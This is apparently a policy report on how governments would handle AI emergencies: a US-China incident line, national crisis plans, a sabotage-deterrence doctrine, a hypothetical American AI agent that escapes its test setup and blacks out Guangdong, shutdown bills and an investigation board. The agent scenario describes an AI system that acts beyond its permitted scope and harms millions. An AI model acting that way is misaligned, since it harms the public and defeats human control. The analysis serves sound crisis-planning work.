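The US-China line can work only if each government hears about incidents from its own companies, as Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States has no federal law that requires such reports. The two governments also need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Triolo expects them to start with agents that enter foreign systems without permission, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold is better for reassurance, because Beijing might find an agent in a power company's network well before it caused a blackout.

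It is also unclear who should answer the call. Bessent leads for the United States, but the Treasury would not run the technical response to an attack on a power grid or control American forces. The State Department's risk reduction centre might be a better choice. Its staff have exchanged routine notices with Moscow around the clock since 1988, originally about missiles, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link for cyber incidents as well. Routine messages show that the line works and is staffed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, similarly want the American and Chinese governments to get used to talking before the first crisis. A line only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

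The US and Chinese militaries also have their own channels. Their crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). A memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). AI could also cause an accident between the two militaries. 虎嗅网's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report that an AI-written analysis wrongly claimed a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the error. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the new channel.

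### How other countries would organise a response

China was the first country to put AI into a national emergency plan. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors. Separate national guidelines follow the usual pattern of Chinese emergency planning, with severity levels from "ordinary" to "particularly major" and four phases of response (preparation, monitoring and warning, handling the incident, and review). The American cyber scale has six levels, so officials on the incident line would need an agreed conversion, for example that orange or above in Washington corresponds to "major" or above in Beijing. No large AI emergency has tested the Chinese plan, so it is unclear how well it would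 work.

In December 2025, Australia decided to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, which assigns each hazard a lead minister and a plan. A National Coordination Mechanism brings agencies and companies together. Grundy and Sadler object that AI incidents match none of the listed hazards. The closest is a cyber incident, but Australia's definition, which is similar to the one in CISA's playbook, doesn't cover a chatbot that guides someone through making a biological weapon. They argue that officials using the cyber plan might call in the wrong people and lose time deciding who leads. They want Australia to name AI as a hazard, with its own plan, exercises and direct contacts in the United States. They also want the law on critical infrastructure to cover companies that supply computing power for frontier models.

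The argument for a separate AI incident plan is strongest on leadership. A full separate plan could cause new confusion when an AI agent breaks into a network, because the cyber plan suits that case well. Naming a lead minister for AI incidents that fit no other hazard category would fix most of the problem. The rapid notification that Australia announced in November would help officials learn of an incident but would not settle who takes charge.

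Britain assigns each emergency to a lead department, and ministers meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR) if it is serious enough. A cyber incident would go to the National Cyber Security Centre and an outbreak to the UK Health Security Agency. Either could consult the AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers also have a power that US officials lack. They can make emergency regulations almost as strong as an Act of Parliament if existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers could probably use them to shut down a model in a British data centre, but not one in the United States.

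The European Union has mostly settled how its 27 governments keep each other informed. Under a cyber crisis blueprint adopted in June 2025, national response teams share technical details through one network, and the officials who manage large incidents are connected through another, EU-CyCLONe. Developers, however, report serious AI incidents to the AI Office, which can restrict a model on the EU market but does not run emergency responses. The AI Office would have to pass the report to the cyber or health network quickly, and it could fail to do so on a weekend.

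### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rival might control the system and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control and endanger the whole world. Because every state can expect this sabotage, none should try to race ahead. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the great powers.

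Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. To keep this arrangement stable, the paper recommends that governments make the steps known in advance, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify more of what they are doing.

The early steps are believable. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war. But Iran replaced them within months, and a developer could recover from a spoiled training run even faster by restarting from a saved copy of the weights. Saboteurs would therefore have to succeed repeatedly against a developer that learned from each attack.

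The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Here it has to strike first, on its own judgement that a rival is close to building something nobody has built. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves customers. The state could start a conflict for nothing by striking too early, or strike too late to have any effect. Bombing a data centre on the soil of a nuclear power might also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent, so the rival may not believe the threat. Fear of sabotage could also lead governments to hide their projects, which would make judgements about them less reliable.

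Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that a threat need not be certain to make a government cautious, and that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy. That prediction is plausible, but the policy has a serious drawback because a government that expects sabotage is more likely to mistake an accident for it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre by mistake, Beijing would be more likely to conclude that the United States had done it deliberately.

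### An American agent cuts power in China

Suppose an American company uses an agent running on a hosted frontier model to look for flaws in practice copies of electricity control software. A configuration error connects the agent to the internet. At 9 a.m. on a winter Tuesday in Guangdong, which is 8 p.m. on Monday in Washington, the agent cuts power to two million people. It also damages three small American utilities that use the same software. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in Virginia.

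Other governments would have reasons to suspect the US government of a deliberate attack. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps its national time, and NSPM-11 directs the NSA to build partnerships with AI developers. It is unclear how the US or China would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, as Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

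| Time after the blackout | What Washington could say | Evidence Beijing would want |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | American servers may be involved; officials are investigating and will call again at a stated time | A named contact with authority over the response |
| 6 hours | The developer has suspended the agent; no US agency ordered the attack; these are the addresses to block | An end to the traffic, which Chinese engineers can check themselves |
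| 12 hours | The agent also hit three American utilities; these passwords are no longer safe | Details of the American damage; the agent's original instructions |
| 24 hours | The probable cause, how confident investigators are, and when more evidence will follow | The full transcript, with proof that nobody has edited it |

The denial at six hours needs the most care. Few officials know about any given covert operation, so the White House would have to ask the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command before denying anything. A false denial would make later ones hard to believe. Until those agencies answer, American officials can truthfully tell Beijing that they are checking.

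Beijing could check much of the transcript against its own grid logs, which should show each command the agent sent at the same second. A match would show that the transcript came from whoever did the damage, but it wouldn't rule out that the person who started the agent had secret orders. The developer could also send Beijing a cryptographic hash of its logs on the first day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. It reveals nothing about the contents, but when the logs arrive a week later, Chinese investigators can use it to confirm that nobody has changed them since the first day.

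The damage to American utilities is evidence that Washington did not plan the attack, because a government would probably avoid hurting its own citizens. Beijing might still suspect a cover story. It would probably put more weight on what its own intelligence services could see, such as whether American forces were moving and whether a second attack followed. Washington should therefore avoid unusual military activity that day, including exercises planned months before.

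Details of the flaw the agent used are harder to share. Chinese engineers need them to protect the rest of the grid, but American utilities run the same software and could be attacked through the same flaw. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Washington could first tell Beijing which component to disconnect, then share the details once the software's maker had a patch. It could announce the timing in advance so that the delay did not look like concealment.

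Beijing might also ask to examine the model weights. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because the weights are what a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal. The two governments could instead ask an institute in a third country, perhaps Singapore, to replay the incident on the developer's servers and report to both. Washington would want similar evidence if a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital, so both governments have a reason to agree in advance on what evidence they would share.

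## Policy change after the emergency

Once responders have stopped an attack or controlled an outbreak, Congress and the White House will face pressure to change the law. The changes they make may depend more on which proposals already exist than on what investigators find.

### Why disasters advance existing proposals

The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three "streams" that run largely independently: problems that people notice, policies that specialists develop, and politics, which shifts with elections and public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly, and an advocate with a proposal ready can get it adopted. A disaster, which Kingdon called a focusing event, can open a window by forcing a problem onto the agenda.

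*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) limits the term "focusing event" to sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest worse to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and officials at the same time. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Public anger over the spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill laws.

Birkland has since become more cautious about what such events achieve, arguing in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that a disaster does not settle what the problem is and may lead to no change. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for schools. Congress responded with harsher penalties and funding for school security, the measures it could most easily pass. An AI agent's attack on a hospital could be just as ambiguous. Some people would call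 for licensing developers, others for buying better defences or stopping the technology altogether.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found negligible health effects.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped granting operating licences to new plants. In February 1980 it resumed allowing new plants to load fuel and run low-power tests, and that August it issued the next full-power licence. It also tightened operator training, required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant, and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. The inspection programme began in 1977, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the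 Three Mile Island Accident*, so the NRC was expanding an existing idea, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act quickly because reactors already needed its permission to operate. Frontier training runs need no such permission, so after an AI disaster Congress would first have to give a regulator its powers. Birkland found that Three Mile Island had less concrete political results than the Exxon Valdez oil spill, partly because nuclear power already divided people sharply.

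The industry later called the NRC's rules excessive. A 1994 report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, said they were pricing nuclear power out of the market, and the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, accepted that some might cost more than their safety benefits were worth. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues instead that a Republican Congress undermined the industry's safety culture in the 1990s. The evacuation rule also gave states an unexpected way to block a plant. New York refused to help plan evacuations for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed not to operate it.

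Egan and colleagues warn that a disaster could set AI back, and they base this partly on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. But Birkland cites research showing that the nuclear industry's political support had collapsed by 1974, and the NRC received no applications to build new plants after 1978. The accident probably deepened an existing decline, so it is weak evidence that one disaster could halt an industry that is still growing fast.

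### Security law after 11 September 2001

President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act made terrorism easier to prosecute and widened surveillance powers. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in late 2002. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004, so Congress passed the main laws before it had an authoritative account of what went wrong.

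Congress later decided that part of the surveillance had gone too far, and in 2015 it ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records under one section of the Patriot Act. In 2014 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, had said it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

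Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* argues that the new department also weakened preparations for other disasters. Congress moved FEMA into the department, even though emergency services had performed reasonably well on the day of the attacks, and FEMA then lost its preparedness work. Hurricane Katrina exposed the weakness in 2005, and Congress returned that work to FEMA in 2006. The merger explains only part of the poor response to Katrina, because FEMA had been declining before 2001 and the storm might have overwhelmed any agency.

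The FBI and CIA stayed outside the Department of Homeland Security, although they had more to do with preventing attacks than FEMA did. FEMA had less political influence and could not resist being moved into the department. The Commerce Department's AI centre, which is small and depends on voluntary agreements, could be in a similar position after an AI disaster. If Congress moved it into an intelligence agency, the centre might lose the trust of the developers and foreign institutes it works with.

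### What followed the incidents of 2026

Kingdon observed that officials take several accidents close together more seriously than a single one, which they can dismiss as a fluke. The many incidents disclosed between July and October 2026 drew attention as a group, but no one has died in them, and the federal response has so far consisted mostly of voluntary measures.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The Super Intelligence Force later told frontier developers to hire their external auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but no statute penalises a developer that misses the deadline.

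The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a separate inquiry into the breach. Neither inquiry appears to have produced public findings by early December.

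Some developers have asked for mandatory rules. OpenAI called for them in September, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block training. A company gives up little by asking for rules while Congress is unlikely to pass them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that company executives saw no chance of regulation passing at that point.

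Congress does not seem to have passed a binding law on frontier AI safety since then. Tam's *United States*, a law firm's analysis from late November, found that the bipartisan proposals had not yet become law, and in early December WPXI reported that there was still no consensus on what a final bill should contain. The nearest thing to a new federal rule for AI companies concerned exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-November, amid a scandal over Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, the Commerce Department moved against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Members of Congress also tried to attach several existing chip bills to the annual defence bill. This fits Kingdon's theory well, since the scandal gave new momentum to proposals that had already been published.

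Safety bills are now ready for the next window too.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Omits incidents during structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent evaluation; government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
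| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Relies on outside organisations to test models |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for a model's unintended harm to others | Most measures start after 18 months, though emergency halt orders would be available almost at once |

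The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had published by 4 June, when Roll Call ran *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach more than six weeks later. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, but it might not have applied to that breach and might not apply to a similar one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, whereas the breach began during an internal test with an unreleased model.

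The incidents and the November elections also seem to have changed how the proposals treat state AI laws. The June draft would have overridden state AI rules for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also have overridden state laws. By December, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER proposals all left stronger state laws in place.

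Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Those votes would be hard to get without a disaster. A Democratic aide quoted by Curi pointed to how the parties cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

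Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's test of chatbots, says the Homeland Security committee will hold one of its first hearings in the new Congress on AI risks to infrastructure and security. She wants the committee to then prioritize legislation (Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*). Others in Congress want a dedicated AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one in the House to protect their jurisdictions. After an emergency, that dispute could take up much of the short time in which new policy can pass.

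### Four directions after a disaster

President Trump and several of his allies want American AI development to keep accelerating. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, supported faster development with closer security ties in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach human-level AI. Supporters can argue that the country needs better AI to defend itself, since attackers can already download capable open-weight models. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals see defensive AI as the only answer to this threat. But a government that relies on a developer for its defence has a reason to overlook that developer's faults. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974.

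Schiff, Trahan, Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy favour binding approval or outside evaluation. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports compulsory audits because more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. A regulator could also stop a developer from cutting safety spending to get ahead of its rivals. However, a licence based on weak tests could give false reassurance, and Westover has the same fear about safety cases. The NRC's experience suggests a partial remedy. After complaints that its rules prescribed rigid methods, it moved towards specifying the result a plant had to achieve. An AI regulator could similarly require that agents in a test cannot reach the internet, and let engineers decide how to ensure this.

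Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that some kind of government project would have to take over the most advanced models, because private start-ups could not protect them from foreign spies and should not have command of superintelligence. This could put security and responsibility under one authority. It could also give a president enormous power and let the officials in charge decide what the public learned about the models' failures. Keeping staff could also be difficult. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of researchers with so much influence that any deal between their companies and Washington would need their support. If they resigned, officials could control the data centres but lack the people who best understand the models.

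Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Neither measure would bind other countries, so Lifland wants a pause to gain time for an agreement with China. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette because the companies admit that it could end human life. If they are right, even a very costly halt could be worthwhile. The main difficulty is that every country with enough computing power would have to join and accept inspections. The Free Press Journal reported in December that Chinese leaders had rejected appeals from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down.

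Different disasters would probably strengthen different proposals. The pairings below are inferences, since no AI catastrophe has tested them.

| Incident | Direction it would favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state uses AI to attack American power plants | Faster development with closer security ties | Blame falls on an enemy, and American defences look too weak |
| One developer's agents disable hospitals after staff ignored warnings | Licensing or audits | An inspector might have caught the fault |
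| A spy steals model weights, or a developer refuses to stop a dangerous model | Government control | The private owner seems unable or unwilling to act |
| Agents spread through many countries and nobody can explain why | An agreed halt | Rival governments are all victims, and engineers have no fix to offer |

The policy response to a biological attack is harder to predict. If the attacker used an open-weight model, Congress might restrict the publication of weights or pass the bipartisan bills on DNA screening, neither of which would require it to decide how dangerous frontier training is.

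The bills already available could shape new policy more than the type of incident does. Congress has bills for audits, licensing and shutdown orders, but none of the leading ones provides for government control of developers. If a disaster happened in early 2027, the most likely result would be a power to order shutdowns, combined with some form of outside evaluation, even if the disaster exposed a different problem.

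### An accident investigation body

Egan and colleagues recommend a way to review AI incidents and learn from them. In November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to assess what caused an incident. Its assessment could give Congress a quick first account, but legislators promoting their own bills are not independent investigators.

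The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is a better example to follow. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, so it can criticise the regulator as well as an airline. Manufacturers provide engineers who understand the equipment, but the board reaches its own conclusions.

An AI board would need legal power to obtain logs, transcripts, model weights and internal messages, and to interview staff. It should be able to rerun the model in a sealed environment on the developer's servers. It would also need to choose its own scope. METR and Redwood's remit, for example, left out the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. The board should also investigate near-misses. Before Three Mile Island, similar malfunctions had occurred at other reactors, but nobody had put the information together, and the NRC later created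 an office to do so.

Engineers will speak more openly if their employer's opponents cannot use the board's conclusions in court. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports on the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use the underlying facts. Congress could give an AI board's reports the same protection. The FBI would need its own investigation, and it and the board should decide early who may handle each piece of evidence.

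The board should publish its findings even if they embarrass an agency. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month, but its final report often takes a year or more. By then, an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. An AI board could publish interim findings as it confirms them and hold back technical details until companies have patched the flaw.

Only a statute would make a review board secure. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no power to compel evidence. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

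### Secrecy, lobbying and lasting powers

According to Curi, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have been privately planning for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the catastrophe is most likely to be a cyberattack. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. The companies are trying to educate members of Congress now so they can shape the laws that follow. OpenAI said its exercises help it prepare for various scenarios and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

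Congress would write worse laws without companies' knowledge. But after a disaster, a legislator with a few days to produce a bill may rely on whoever supplies a finished text. A developer could propose audits that it can easily afford but a smaller rival cannot, or a cap on its own liability. Congress could reduce this risk by holding hearings on draft bills before an emergency, with victims and independent researchers as witnesses, and by publishing the wording that companies propose.

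Secrecy would make such influence harder to detect. Officials have to keep intelligence sources, unpatched flaws and instructions for making weapons secret, but they may also be tempted to classify evidence that their own agency ignored a warning. The board could put the dangerous details in a sealed annex and publish the sequence of decisions. The congressional intelligence committees could then check whether officials had withheld too much.

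Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. The Patriot Act's authority for collecting business records, which the NSA used to collect telephone records in bulk, was due to expire in 2005, but Congress repeatedly extended it. Presidents were still renewing the national emergency over Iran more than 40 years after President Carter declared it in 1979. A power to shut down AI models could last as long, and a later president might use it against a company that criticised the government.

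Congress could make the power expire six months after the investigation board's final report, which would give members time to read the findings before voting on an extension. Expiry dates alone did not prevent repeated extensions after 2001, so the law could also require officials to report each order they gave, the evidence for it and whether it stopped any harm. A court could review each order within days and cancel it if the government could no longer justify it.
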